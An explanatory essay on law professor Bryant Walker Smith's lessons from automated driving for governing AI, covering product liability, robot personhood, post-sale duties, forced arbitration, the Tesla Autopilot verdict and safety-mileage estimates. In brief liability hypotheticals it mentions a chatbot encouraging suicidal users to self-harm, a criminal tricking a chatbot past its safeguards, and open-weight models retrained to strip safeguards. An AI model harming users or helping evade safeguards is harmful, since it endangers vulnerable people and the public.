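# Bryant Walker Smith on what automated driving teaches about governing AI

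## What does Smith carry over from automated driving, and does he think AI needs its own law?

Bryant Walker Smith is a law professor at the University of South Carolina who was a civil engineer working in transportation before he turned to law. He has studied how automated driving affects the law since 2011 and now applies that work to artificial intelligence in general. According to *Bryant Walker Smith*, a profile from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, he taught the first law course on automated driving in 2012, drafted a model law on the subject, and coauthored the levels of driving automation, an influential scale for classifying such systems. He has also testified before the US Senate Commerce Committee and vice-chaired a US Department of Transportation advisory committee.

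Automated driving means that a system drives and its user need not watch the road. It is easily confused with driver assistance, in which a system steers or brakes while a human driver stays attentive. Company marketing adds to the confusion. In *Publications*, the annotated list of his works, Smith classes Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" as driver assistance because its user must still pay attention.

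AI exceptionalism is the view that AI is so unlike earlier technologies that it needs its own body of law. Smith does not seem to use the phrase, but it describes a view he doubts. The debate predates chatbots. In 1996 the American judge Frank Easterbrook told a conference on the law of cyberspace that it might as well study "the law of the horse". According to *Unsettled Law* (2024), Easterbrook expected many predictions about new technologies to fail, so fitting the law to them would waste effort, and he saw no need for a special "Torts and Cyberspace". Smith's position on cars is fairly close to Easterbrook's, but his position on AI is harder to place.

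### The 2023 slides

In December 2023 Smith put his lessons into a slide deck, *What Automated Driving Can Teach Us About Generative AI*. The deck consists of headings and contains almost no full arguments, so the reasons have to come from his other writing, some of which is about AI and some only about vehicles.

Smith begins with the status quo, which "is not perfect". In *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record*, his written replies to three senators after a hearing on self-driving cars, Smith (2026) says that a hundred people die on US roads each day. He has made the same point about the status quo when writing about AI. In *DALL-E Does Palsgraf*, an article in which he has an image generator illustrate a famous court case, Smith (2023) wrote that existing arrangements are full of distortions and ambiguities that people seldom admit to, and that AI tools can force people to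 confront them.

Under the next heading, "Progress is about replacing old problems with new problems", Smith told the senators that automated cars might obey the rules of the road consistently but might also give a handful of companies great power over daily life. One new problem he identifies with AI is overreliance, which is common wherever people automate things but is often left out of discussions of AI.

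Smith also warns about hype, which "obscures performance and distorts expectations". A piece on the robotics site Robohub recalls a 2013 radio interview in which a reporter declared that "the technology is here". Smith replied that nobody had designed the research cars to handle the full range of unsupervised driving at a reasonable level of risk, or shown that they could. People who believe the technology is ready blame consumers, governments or lawyers for holding it up. Some expectations about AI have instead been too low. In *How Academia Should Approach AI*, an address given in Beijing, Smith (2023) mocked the earlier assumption that AI would disrupt "unskilled" work long before it reached the "skilled" kind.

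The heading "Automation depends on humans" has the most evidence behind it. Smith told the senators that when traffic signals failed in part of San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo robotaxis added to the gridlock because their requests for help overwhelmed the remote human staff. Image generators also depend on hidden human work. In the DALL-E article, Smith notes that more than 25,000 workers labelled the 14 million pictures in ImageNet, a popular training dataset, and that web users check labels whenever they click on crosswalks to prove they are human.

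After two headings about law ("Existing law is still relevant" and "This involves soft law, legal fictions, and legal creativity"), Smith turns to three questions. One is whether a developer must prove that its system is safe or a regulator must prove that it is dangerous. Whoever has this burden of proof loses if nobody can show either.

Smith also carries over a point about categories. Humans may be a system's designers, its users, its subjects or elements of it, and an application may be a product, a service, an agent, an instrument or even a person. The category affects liability. If a chatbot is treated as a product, product liability law may apply, which makes sellers pay for injuries from defective products, whereas a person injured by a service usually has to prove carelessness. Smith repeated nearly the same list in Beijing and also asked what counts as a single robot, or even a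 single human, once machines are all connected.

The remaining question, "Defaults and deviances", has the motto "Companies drive vehicles", Smith's view that the developer of an automated vehicle is its driver. Under it he lists authorities, restrictions, obligations and liabilities, and a choice between a "right to repair" and a "right of contract". The slide is so terse that any reading involves some guesswork, but a plausible one is that the law first names a responsible party by default, and the argument then moves to who may depart from that default, such as whether an owner may alter a machine against the terms of the maker's contract. The deck ends with centralization and power, which Smith ranks above automation itself.

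### Driverless cars under laws written for drivers

The claim that existing law still matters rests on Smith's lengthy research into whether self-driving cars were legal. When he began, the press was reporting as settled fact that they were not. *Automated Vehicles are Probably Legal in the United States* (Smith, 2013), a short version of the work, cites a *New York Times* op-ed that called them illegal in all fifty states. Smith suspected that people were assuming this without checking, so he checked the law himself and published a study of about a hundred pages in 2012 and an updated law review article in 2014. His summary of that article starts from the principle that everything is permitted unless prohibited, which means that anyone who calls an invention illegal has to find the prohibition.

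The best candidate was a treaty, the 1949 Geneva Convention on Road Traffic. It ranks with an act of Congress, so no state can repeal it or legislate around it. Article 8, as reproduced in Stanford CIS (2012), requires every vehicle to have a driver, and drivers must "at all times be able to control their vehicles or guide their animals". When the treaty was drafted, Americans were shipping their cars to Europe and encountering horses, livestock and varied local customs, and governments wanted common rules.

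Smith offers two ways for an automated car to meet the requirement of control. On a cautious reading, a human can control the car if they can start it, stop it and intervene during the trip. On a bolder reading, nobody needs to sit behind the wheel. The car is under control if it drives at least as safely, reasonably and lawfully as a human would, whether its legal driver is a human, a computer or a company.

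The cautious reading, which Smith gives in his 2014 summary, was enough for the research cars of 2013. A robotaxi with an empty front seat depends more on the bolder reading, and there Smith is stretching the text. Article 1 defines a driver as a "person" who drives or who has actual physical control. A company is legally a person, but hardly the kind the drafters had in mind, since they were also thinking of people leading herds down a road. Smith more or less acknowledged this when he predicted that the technology would shape the reading of the treaty far more than the treaty would shape the technology. The argument was still going on in 2020, when he published an essay that, according to his list of publications, covers competing interpretations of the driver requirement and the efforts at a United Nations forum to settle them.

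Smith found fewer obstacles to automated driving in federal regulation. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets the standards that new vehicles must meet, and he found only one rule, about emergency flashers, that might be a problem.

State vehicle codes were messier. They assume a licensed human who exercises human judgment, and some of their rules make little sense without one. New York required a driver to keep one hand on the wheel but, as Smith observed, did not require her to steer. The District of Columbia required a driver's "full time and attention". Rules that call for "reasonable" or "prudent" driving are more common and more awkward. People use these words to judge a driver's split-second choice after the event. In an automated car, a designer made the choice months earlier, and the codes do not settle whether that choice must match a reasonable human driver's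 or be better.

On Smith's account, the automated-vehicle laws passed by Nevada, Florida and California mainly restricted something that was probably already lawful. This surprised people at the time, when newspapers were describing the laws as legalizing the vehicles. Nevada required special registration of the car and its operator, while neighboring Arizona, where a similar bill had failed, had no such requirement.

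In a press interview that Stanford CIS excerpted, *When Regulating Self-Driving Cars, Who's at the Wheel?*, Smith conceded that whether existing law allows automated driving comes down to interpretation or enforcement discretion. A state that wants automated driving will find that its laws already allow it, and a hostile state will find that they don't. That is a large concession, because it makes the answer depend on politics as well as law. Still, later events have favored his conclusion. By 2026 Waymo was active in both California and Texas, and the 1949 treaty had not stopped it.

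The heading about soft law, legal fictions and legal creativity is easiest to understand in light of Smith's work on driving, which has an example to match each term, although the matching here is an inference. Soft law means standards and guidance that are not binding by themselves. The levels of driving automation began as soft law, in the form of a technical vocabulary. A legal fiction treats something as true because the law works better that way. *Georgia and Virginia legislation for automated driving and delivery robots* (Robohub, 2017) describes a Georgia bill that used both. The bill borrowed terms from the engineering standard and designated the manufacturer as the driver of a vehicle that drives itself. Reading "control" to mean good driving rather than a hand on the wheel is a reasonable example of legal creativity.

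Smith is still open to new rules. The 2014 article included draft statutory language for states that wanted to clear up the doubt. It also recommended modest steps to increase certainty without regulating too early: regulators and standards bodies should agree on vocabulary, NHTSA should announce what it might regulate and when, and states should review their own codes to see how they apply.

"Relevant" also does not mean "sufficient". In *Law and Technology*, a short page with a rough list of ten things people mean by the phrase, Smith separates "legal implications of new technologies" from "policymaking for new technologies". "Probably legal" is a finding about implications, namely that existing law applies to the new machine. Whether that law handles the machine well is a policy question that reading statutes will not settle.

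### What lawyers should learn from an image generator

Smith's most direct attempt to bring AI and legal thinking together is the DALL-E article, which he wrote in 2022, when OpenAI's system for making pictures from written descriptions was still open only by invitation. Smith gave DALL-E the facts of *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad*, a case most American law students read in their first year. A railroad employee helping a man onto a moving train knocked a package from his arms. The package held fireworks, which exploded, and a platform scale toppled and injured Helen Palsgraf. Judge Benjamin Cardozo, for the majority, held that the railroad had done no wrong to someone standing so far away. Judge William Andrews, in dissent, thought that everyone owes care to the world at large. Smith generated images from each judge's account of the facts.

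Unlike a calculator, DALL-E is what engineers call nondeterministic. It starts from random dots, so the same request gives a different picture each time. Lawyers tend to find this alarming, but Smith replies that the law is itself "an indeterministic system that often pretends otherwise". In most civil cases, a claimant needs to show only that her version is more than 50 percent likely to be true. Scholars put proof beyond reasonable doubt at about 95 percent. The people who set these standards know that courts applying them will sometimes be wrong.

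Setting a standard also means choosing which kind of error to accept more often. Lowering the standard of proof in criminal trials means that fewer guilty people go free but more innocent people go to prison. Automatic braking involves the same tradeoff, since a system tuned to catch every real object in the road may also brake for objects that are not there. On this view, the useful question about an AI tool is how often it makes each kind of error and how much harm each kind does.

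This is a good corrective for a lawyer who rejects a tool because it is sometimes wrong, but it proves less than it may seem to. A convicted person can appeal and can usually read a judge's reasons. The mistakes of many juries are also scattered, whereas one widely used model can make the same mistake everywhere at once. Smith raises a related concern in his list of takeaways. He expects future debates to be less about humans versus machines than about centralized versus decentralized systems, and asks whether there should be "a single DALL-E or a million". He also compares AI tools to funhouse mirrors, saying the tools can worsen or lessen existing discrimination, and predicts that machines will become the intended readers of many documents as well as their authors.

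### Where Smith allows that AI may be new

Smith's Beijing address qualifies his slides from the same month on what automated driving can teach. Speaking to legal scholars on 16 December 2023, he named eight tasks for anyone working on AI policy. One was to "contextualize AI", since not every change is unprecedented, and human bodies and societies may be as complex and unpredictable as any AI system. The next was to "recognize the novel". He thought AI might break with the past through exponential improvement, very fast social change or a massive concentration of power, and also because people might come to see it as human or even godlike. He described the lessons of earlier technologies as "limited".

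He reconciles the two instructions by asking people to say what they mean, such as whether they are talking about a chatbot or artificial general intelligence, and about five years or fifty. He also separates six common fears about AI: "mass murder, control, displacement, disempowerment, disruption, and discomfort". The list seems to run from the gravest to the mildest, and his publications page includes a resource called "Hierarchy of AI Fears". Smith does not spell this out in the address, but the list divides the question of whether "AI" needs its own law into six. Discomfort may call for no law at all, while displacement of workers is a matter for labour and tax policy, and mass murder calls for something much stricter.

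In *For Humankind*, a keynote, Smith (2025) describes the fallacy of moving one or two things into the future and freezing the rest. His example is *The Jetsons*, the 1960s cartoon set in the 2060s, where families travel in flying cars but still steer them by hand, and the jokes about women drivers have not changed. People commit this fallacy when they imagine powerful AI in today's society, and also when they assume that today's statutes will be unchanged when that AI arrives.

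Smith made his firmest statement that AI may need new law in February 2026, answering a question from Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester about whether new jobs could make up for those that automated trucks would remove. He told her that her concern was justified and that he had no good answers. He said AI might be one more round of creative destruction, in which new jobs replace old ones, or it might bring an "unprecedented shift" after which labour and capital are fully interchangeable and the lost jobs do not come back. Nobody knows which will happen, or when, he said, and the transition will hurt people either way.

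Smith wrote that people have long invented legal structures to manage scarcity and control, starting with property rights and later adding patents, common carriers (businesses such as railroads that must serve everyone) and corporations. AI "may require similar innovations", he wrote, so that individuals can capture the economic value of their ideas and information as well as their labour. He wanted both courts and governments to take part, and thought that AI agents might one day help people with shared needs bargain collectively with companies.

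Read alongside his work on cars, these passages suggest that Smith looks first to existing law when a machine injures someone, but is willing to consider new institutions where AI may change who holds wealth and power. Even then he draws on precedents such as the fence and the patent, so he has in mind the kind of invention that law has managed before.

### Dickinson's argument for doing less

Gregory Dickinson of the University of Nebraska is much more sceptical than Smith. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that the common law, the general rules judges have built up case by case, is ready for AI as it stands. He writes that "fraud is still fraud" and "harm is still harm", and argues that legislatures do more harm by hurrying than by waiting.

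Smith describes a historical cycle in which people marvel at an invention, come to fear it and then regulate it. The Catholic Church hailed the printing press as a "divine art" and later drew up an index of forbidden books. In 1899 a Brooklyn newspaper warned that magazines were spreading "brain-rot". In the 1950s a psychiatrist blamed comics for juvenile delinquency, the Senate held hearings, and publishers censored themselves for decades to avoid government regulation.

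Dickinson also gives three reasons why he expects technology statutes to turn out badly. Legislators cannot gather the scattered, fast-changing knowledge a good rule needs. Large companies shape the rules, and small rivals then cannot afford to comply. For example, the small network Bluesky stopped operating in Mississippi after the state required social media platforms to verify ages. And agencies find it so laborious to revise their rules that the rules outlast the technology they were written for. He therefore argues that legal change should be "rare, modest, and general".

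Smith has at times sounded much like this. In another press interview, *As self-driving cars come to more states, regulators take a back seat*, he said that special regimes for automated vehicles "may not be necessary" and were probably focused on the wrong things. But the two men disagree about the state's role. In 2026 Smith asked Congress for direction and money so that federal officials could regulate automated driving proactively, and complained that the staff of one McDonald's would easily outnumber NHTSA's automation team. He also called the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 "a monumental safety accomplishment". That act governs a single technology, which is a problem for Dickinson's pattern. Much of his history concerns media, where the danger was an idea in somebody's head. Cars were killing people, and Congress stepped in even though the general law of negligence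 had been available for half a century.

Arguments for new AI law usually start from gaps in that same negligence law. Ramakrishnan, who gives negligence a qualified defence in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, writes that most scholarship on AI liability has been hostile to it and has favoured some other regime. One gap is that negligence generally covers only harm that a careful person could have foreseen. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, in the *Journal of Tort Law*, considers an AI agent that injures someone in a way so novel or obscure that its developer says nobody could have foreseen it. If judges accept that defence, developers of the least predictable systems will face the least liability. The article treats the defence as a misallocation of responsibility, which supports applying negligence law better and only partly supports replacing it.

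Solow-Niederman (2024), in *Do Cases Generate Bad AI Law?*, raises a different objection, which applies more to Dickinson than to Smith. She argues that courts are already regulating AI without anybody recognizing it as regulation. Current lawsuits are settling who can seek redress and what counts as an AI injury. If she is right, leaving AI to the common law is itself a policy, and private litigants set its agenda.

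Timing seems a harder problem than either of these, because a negligence suit comes after the injury. That is tolerable for a broken leg, but if the first fear on Smith's list came true, no court could repair the damage and no company could pay for it. Automated driving also requires early judgments. Smith told the senators that directly establishing an automated driving system's safety takes millions of miles on real roads, so regulators have to form a view before the evidence is in. To do that, an official needs the authority to ask questions early and to stop a deployment. Road law already provides such an official, since states can order an unsafe vehicle off the road, but most AI systems have no registration that a state could revoke. Smith asks Congress to strengthen this kind of oversight for cars. In the same letter, he is fairly specific about wages and data when he discusses AI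 in general, but he says little about who should examine a powerful model before its release.

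## Who should answer when an AI product causes harm?

Smith thinks the company that develops and deploys an automated vehicle should answer when the vehicle hurts someone, because he regards that company as the driver. For this reason, he rejects the words "self-driving" and "driverless" in *Written Testimony of Professor Bryant Walker Smith* (2026), which he prepared for a Senate hearing.

A company can act only through agents. In law, an agent acts on behalf of someone else, the principal, who generally answers for what the agent does on the job. Smith told the senators that automated driving companies have machine agents, meaning the hardware and software that do the driving, and human agents, such as the remote staff who communicate with vehicles, passengers and first responders. On this view, when a robotaxi blocks an intersection, the company was driving, whether the software or a remote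 assistant made the mistake.

Drivers have duties as well as liabilities. A human who runs a red light gets a ticket, and Smith reports that local officials want to know how to hold companies accountable for the same everyday violations. A company may also take on duties that used to belong to owners and passengers. Under federal law, a car is not necessarily defective just because its owner neglects it or its passengers don't wear seatbelts. But an automated driving system could be defective if it drives the car under those conditions when nobody should.

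This is Smith's own view, and regulators have not always shared it. In 2016 NHTSA told Google that it would treat the self-driving system itself as the driver under federal vehicle standards. Smith (2017) points out in *Automated Driving and Product Liability* that this interpretation covers only those standards. State vehicle codes generally expect a driver to be a legal person, which software is not.

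### Why not blame the robot?

Smith's 2023 slides include "person" among the categories an AI application might fall into, though he had already ruled out that category for robots. *It's Not the Robot's Fault!* (Smith and Neznamov, 2019) compares American and Russian law on "cyberphysical systems", which combine software with hardware that acts on the physical world. Andrey Neznamov, a Russian legal scholar, has some sympathy for the idea that such a system could one day be a legal person, but Smith has none.

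One of Smith's objections to robot personhood is that nobody can say where a robot begins and ends. An automated car could be one system, a thousand systems if each of its electronic control units counts separately, or a millionth of a system if every car connected to the manufacturer is included. He also thinks personhood would achieve nothing. Engineers can make a robot safer by changing its programming, so there is no point in fining or jailing it. It has no money to compensate victims, and a company can insure it even if it isn't a legal person. Lawyers have mostly used corporate personhood to limit liability, which should worry anyone who hopes robot personhood would expand it.

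The article is about robots, but the boundary problem seems at least as bad for chatbots. A developer may run thousands of copies of one model at once, and it would be hard to say which copy committed the wrong.

"Agent" is a more useful label, but it does not settle who pays until somebody identifies the principal. Smith and Neznamov note that a court could treat a robot as its user's agent and hold the user liable, much as an employer is liable for an employee. A robotaxi passenger controls little beyond the destination, so it is natural to call the company the driver. AI agents that write code or buy things for a customer are harder to classify, because both the customer and the developer give them instructions. If the customer tells an AI agent to break into a bank's network, "instrument" may be the better word, since the customer is using it as a burglar uses a crowbar. Smith's work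 on vehicles does not extend the argument to AI agents, but doing so suggests that "companies drive" works best where the user has little control.

The choice between product and service matters more for a chatbot than for a car, which is plainly a product even if its software may not be. Software companies have long relied on contracts to define what they owe their customers, but that protection may be weakening. A commentary from the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), written after verdicts in two trials about social media, describes American tort law (the law of civil wrongs) as expanding into consumer relationships that contracts used to govern.

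### How a claim against the seller works

After an ordinary crash, the victim usually sues a driver for negligence and has to show that the driver's unreasonable behavior caused the injury. If a computer was driving, there may be no careless human to sue. The decisions came from the system and the people who designed it, so the victim is more likely to sue the companies that made or sold the system.

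In a product liability case, the victim must typically prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. A manufacturing defect is a flaw in the individual item, such as a cracked brake line, and the maker may have to pay even if it ran its factory well. A design defect affects every item made to the same plan, and the victim generally has to show that the design was unreasonable, often by pointing to a reasonable alternative. Inadequate instructions or warnings can also make a product defective.

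Smith expects many cases about automated cars to depend on whether the system performed unreasonably. A victim could argue that a human driver would have avoided the crash, or that another automated system would have. Both comparisons concern that one crash, so even if a company can prove that its cars have prevented tens of thousands of injuries elsewhere, this will generally be irrelevant.

A company can be liable where a human driver would not be. Suppose a careless driver runs a stop sign at a rural intersection and hits a car that had the right of way. Nobody would blame a human driving the second car, but a jury might expect a computer to have noticed that the other car was not slowing down and to have moved out of the way. The careless driver may have very little insurance, so the injured people could collect some or all of their damages from the second car's manufacturer.

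Smith concludes that current product liability law, though imperfect, is "probably compatible" with automated driving. He expects the industry to bear "a bigger slice of a smaller pie", meaning a larger share of total crash costs, which would fall because automated vehicles would crash less than human drivers.

To see whether companies could afford this liability, Smith imagined a country where computers do all the driving and the industry pays 54 percent of the total cost of crashes to society. If automation halved that total cost, liability would add about $15,000 to the price of each new car, or eight cents to each mile of a robotaxi ride. For comparison, the inflation-adjusted cost of fuel varied between eight and eighteen cents a mile from 1990, with little apparent effect on how far people drove. Smith admits that some of his assumptions are arbitrary and calls the results order-of-magnitude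 estimates. He also argues more simply that delivery companies, such as those that deliver pizza, already pay when their employees drive carelessly and pass the cost on to customers, who keep buying.

This is decent evidence that liability will not destroy the industry, but it is less reassuring for victims. In the motor vehicle verdicts Smith examined, defendants won 35 percent of negligence cases and 53 percent of product liability cases. Product cases often need expensive expert witnesses, so a lawyer may turn down a client with a relatively minor injury, such as a broken wrist. Treating the company as the driver could help, because the victim might then argue that the company drove badly, as she would against a human driver, without having to find the flaw in its software. Smith does not draw this conclusion in his testimony, but it seems to follow from his view.

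The "smaller pie" may not apply to AI in general. Automated cars replace human drivers, who kill many people. Smith warns that the safety argument for other machines may be harder to find, and observes that small drones do not replace "particularly dangerous humans with wings". He was writing about machines that act in the physical world, but the same doubt applies to chatbots. Some of the harm they cause may replace existing harm, and some may be additional.

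### A careful company with a bad product

The hardest cases are those in which a company took every reasonable precaution but its product still behaved unreasonably. Smith and Neznamov imagine a manufacturer that simulates billions of kilometres of driving but misses the particular sunlight that makes its car swerve into a truck. They compare this to a 1944 American case in which a bottler had to pay after one of its soda bottles exploded, even though it may have had no way of finding the fracture that caused the explosion.

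Courts briefly extended that strict liability (liability without fault) to designs and warnings. Most states have since retreated and now judge a design by the risks foreseeable at the time of sale. This rule would give AI developers the same defence that *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* warns about in negligence cases.

Smith and Neznamov think the law has several ways to hold manufacturers liable when an AI product causes harm. Courts could expect more of a reasonable manufacturer, including supervision and updates after the sale. They could also return to strict liability or read "foreseeable" broadly. Smith and Neznamov argue that technology leaders can hardly call lesser harms unforeseeable when they keep warning that AI might exterminate or enslave humanity.

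The article proposes matching liability to a person's role and degree of fault. In its example, a passer-by is liable only for harm caused deliberately or recklessly, while users and maintenance companies are also liable for harm caused by carelessness. Developers and deployers are liable whenever the system performs unreasonably, even if they were careful. Where the law requires an insurer, it pays for any harm and then recovers the money from whoever was responsible.

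Smith and Neznamov use a delivery robot on a sidewalk to illustrate who might be liable. If a jogger deliberately kicks the robot into the path of a cyclist, the jogger is liable for the cyclist's injuries. If the robot causes a crash because nobody cleaned its sensors, the maintenance company is liable. If it causes a crash because it misreads good data from clean sensors, the developer or deployer is liable. They present this as one possible arrangement and say that others could look quite different. They forecast more definitely that existing law will "bend rather than break", even for a runaway robot many steps removed from its human designers.

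That forecast seems sound for a robot with a known manufacturer, but it is weaker for software that strangers have copied and altered, because a court must identify a responsible party before it can hold one liable.

### What a company owes after the sale

In *Proximity-Driven Liability* (2014), Smith argues that companies could come to owe more to the people their products endanger. He uses "proximity" to mean a seller's information about, access to and control over its products, their users and how they use them. His main example is the connected car.

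The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American product liability law, describes warning past customers about a new danger as difficult and "daunting", and says that requiring a warning for every risk could place crushing burdens on sellers. That made sense when a manufacturer sold a toaster and had no further contact with the buyer, but it makes less sense when Microsoft updates a customer's computer several times a month. If a company can reach every buyer at little cost, a court may decide that a reasonable company would have done so, and the company could then be liable for failing to warn or even for failing to update.

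Smith adds that liability can in turn increase proximity. A company that is unsure what it might owe has reason to monitor its products more closely or rent them out as a service. This gives it more knowledge and control, so courts may expect still more of it. Smith suspects that sellers are bringing this on themselves "perhaps unwittingly and probably unwillingly".

Smith applies the idea to cars, but it also transfers well to AI models that a company runs on its own servers. Every request passes through the company's computers, so the company can look for dangerous patterns of use, suspend an account or change the model for everyone overnight. Carmakers have a harder time when a recall requires a trip to a repair shop. Smith says such recalls generally reach only about 75 percent of vehicles. A company that learns its chatbot is encouraging suicidal users to harm themselves would therefore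 struggle to argue that it had no practical way to respond.

Other developers release a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it learned in training. Anyone who downloads them can run the model privately and retrain it to remove its safeguards. The developer usually cannot see who is using the model or for what, and cannot recall the copies. On Smith's reasoning, the developer's duties after release should shrink along with its control.

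This creates an awkward incentive, since a company could escape duties by giving up control. One answer is to expect developers to take more care before release, because that is their last chance to prevent misuse. Smith's 2014 article also covers "negligent enabling", in which a company carelessly makes it possible for somebody else to do harm. Courts could apply that idea to a developer that published a dangerous model after its own tests showed how easily people could misuse it. A business that hosts a downloaded model for customers would have its own proximity and therefore its own duties. These approaches do little about a criminal who runs the model on a private computer, so governments would need something other than product liability for that case.

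### Forced arbitration

A right to sue does little for customers who have already signed it away through forced arbitration, a contract term that sends their claims to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Smith told the senators that forced arbitration is "a betrayal of the public's trust".

Smith objects to arbitration clauses partly because they leave people little choice. They are so common that consumers cannot realistically avoid them, and states cannot protect their residents from them because of how the Supreme Court has read the Federal Arbitration Act. Smith can avoid a ride-hailing company's terms by driving his own used car, but a blind person cannot, so the people to whom automated driving promises the most freedom are the least able to refuse those terms.

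Smith also objects that arbitration is secret and isolates the people harmed. Arbitration clauses often forbid class actions, so a problem that affects thousands of people becomes thousands of disputes, each too small to pursue. The public may never learn of the pattern, and people can't tell good companies from bad ones. Juries also lose the chance to express what their community considers acceptable.

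Smith accepts arbitration that is voluntary, transparent and open to review, among other conditions. Defenders of arbitration usually argue that it is cheaper and quicker than a lawsuit, and Smith's own figures on the cost of product liability cases partly support this, especially for minor injuries. But these advantages justify offering arbitration, not requiring it. If it really is the better deal, companies should be able to persuade customers to choose it after a dispute begins.

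Smith makes the argument about mobility companies, but it applies equally to AI services whose customers accept the terms with a click. It may matter more there, because the person a chatbot harms is often the customer, whereas someone hit by a car may never have signed anything.

### The Tesla verdict

One of the best-known cases about vehicle automation arose from a 2019 crash in Florida. A Tesla owner was using Autopilot, the company's driver assistance system, when his car went through a stop sign and hit two people, killing one and seriously injuring the other. Smith explains that the victims could sue Tesla and bring the case before a jury only because they were not its customers and had not agreed to arbitrate.

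Because Autopilot was not automated driving, the human was still the driver and was supposed to be watching the road, but he had reached for a dropped phone. The case therefore tests whether a company can share the blame when a human relies too much on its product, rather than Smith's claim that companies drive their automated vehicles.

According to Smith, Tesla insisted for years that it did not have key data about the crash. Then an independent computer expert recovered the data from a module in the car, and Tesla acknowledged that it also had this "collision snapshot" on its own servers.

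In August 2025 the jury put 67 percent of the fault on the driver and 33 percent on Tesla. It valued the victims' losses at about $129 million, which made Tesla's share roughly $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 the trial judge upheld the resulting $243 million judgment and said the evidence "more than supports" the verdict.

Tesla said after the verdict that it would appeal, and large awards often shrink. A 1989 federal study that Smith cites in his 2017 article found that 71 percent of awards of $1 million or more were later reduced through appeals and settlements. But the punitive damages are a little under five times Tesla's share of the compensation, within the single-digit ratio the Supreme Court usually expects.

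The verdict fits what Smith wrote in 2017. He predicted that driver assistance would lead to claims that a company had misrepresented its system or failed to guard against foreseeable misuse. Discussing an earlier fatal Tesla crash, he observed that a car's safety and assistance systems can expose its manufacturer to liability it might not otherwise have faced. The jury reasoned similarly but still assigned most of the fault to the driver.

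Smith does not apply the case to chatbots, but it probably holds lessons for AI developers. A warning to check the output may not protect a company whose advertising encourages people to trust the product. The missing data also suggests that people who sue over a hosted model could struggle to get evidence. The records they need will often be on the defendant's servers, and there will be no wrecked car from which an expert could recover a copy.

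### Stricter liability for AI

Law professor Gabriel Weil goes further than Smith. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that courts should treat training and deploying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, a category that includes blasting with explosives. Developers would then have to pay for the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous, even if they had been careful.

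Suppose a criminal tricks a chatbot into helping with an attack, even though its safeguards were as good as anyone could build. The developer would probably not be liable under Smith and Neznamov's sample rule, if that rule is extended from robots to software, because the system performed reasonably, but it might be liable under Weil's rule. The two rules are closer when a careful company sells a system that behaves badly, because both could hold the company liable.

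Weil also considers catastrophes too large for any company to pay for. If bankruptcy caps what a developer can lose, the threat of a lawsuit will not make it careful enough. He therefore proposes punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have become much worse, so that developers pay for the extra risk while they still have the money. The proposal is clever, but it works only if a near miss comes before the disaster and a jury can estimate how likely the disaster was. The Supreme Court's limits on punitive damages would also be an obstacle if the near miss did little harm.

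Smith's 2017 article suggests that if liability makes a safer product more expensive, fewer people will buy it, and some of those who don't will suffer injuries it would have prevented. This argument is strong when applied to cars that crash less than human drivers do, but much weaker for an AI system whose worst risk doesn't exist in the practice it replaces. Weil's case for strict liability is most persuasive for such systems.

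In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and create a federal product liability claim against their developers. The bill would settle by statute a question that Smith leaves to the courts. In 2017 he thought such liability problems called for "exploration rather than legislation", at least at first, though he was writing about cars. The bill would also allow claims against companies that deploy a model after substantially modifying it. These could include a business that removes an open model's safeguards, but a claim would be little use against someone who did the same but was anonymous or couldn't pay damages.

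## Should regulators judge the technology or the company behind it?

Smith advises regulators, who have to decide before a machine is on the road, to look at the company behind it. He told the senators that the best proxy for the safety of automated vehicles is the trustworthiness of the companies that develop and deploy them. By trustworthiness he means integrity, which doesn't depend on what the public thinks of the company.

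The advice follows partly from his view that companies drive. If the company is the driver, its vehicle is only as safe as the company is. The other reason is that investigators have much less to go on before deployment than after a crash, when they can study what the vehicle did if they have credible data. In his slide deck *The Trustworthy Automated Driving Company*, Smith (2019) answered the question "How safe is safe enough?" separately for these two situations. A system that has failed should have been at least as safe as a human in that maneuver, at least as safe as a comparable system, and safer than the last system to fail. For a system not yet deployed, he wrote "This is tricky!" and asked for reasonable confidence that the developer is worthy of trust.

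Most of Smith's examples are cars, but in his slides *Automation* he asks whether the companies behind "new technologies" in general deserve trust.

### How many miles would prove a car safe?

Smith's premise is that safety is hard to measure in advance. RAND, an American research organization, published the standard calculation in 2016. Human drivers kill many people in total but few per mile, about 1.09 for every 100 million miles in the figures RAND used. If an automated fleet had the same death rate, its chance of driving *n* miles without killing anyone would be about e^(−*rn*), where *r* is the death rate per mile. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a fleet is no deadlier than human drivers requires it to drive far enough without a death that this chance falls to 5 percent. Setting e^(−*rn*) equal to 0.05 gives *n* ≈ 3/*r*, or about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day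 and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

The required distance rises as human driving gets safer. NHTSA estimates that the rate fell to 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles in the first half of 2026 (Potter, 2026, *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*). At that rate, the required distance is about 294 million miles. By the same method and at RAND's original rate, a fleet that had killed one person would need about 435 million miles.

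Early milestones therefore prove very little about deaths. Waymo announced its first million driverless miles in February 2023, but average human drivers would cover a million miles without killing anyone about 99 percent of the time. Injuries are much more common, and RAND counted 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles in 2013. About four million miles without an injury would therefore be enough to show an injury rate no higher than that of human drivers. That is closer to the "millions of miles" Smith mentioned to the senators.

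So the premise is strongest for a new system and a rare, severe harm. It weakens once a fleet has driven hundreds of millions of miles and researchers can compare its crash rate with that of human drivers. Even then, if the developer has rewritten the software during those miles, it can't simply combine the miles driven with the old and new versions.

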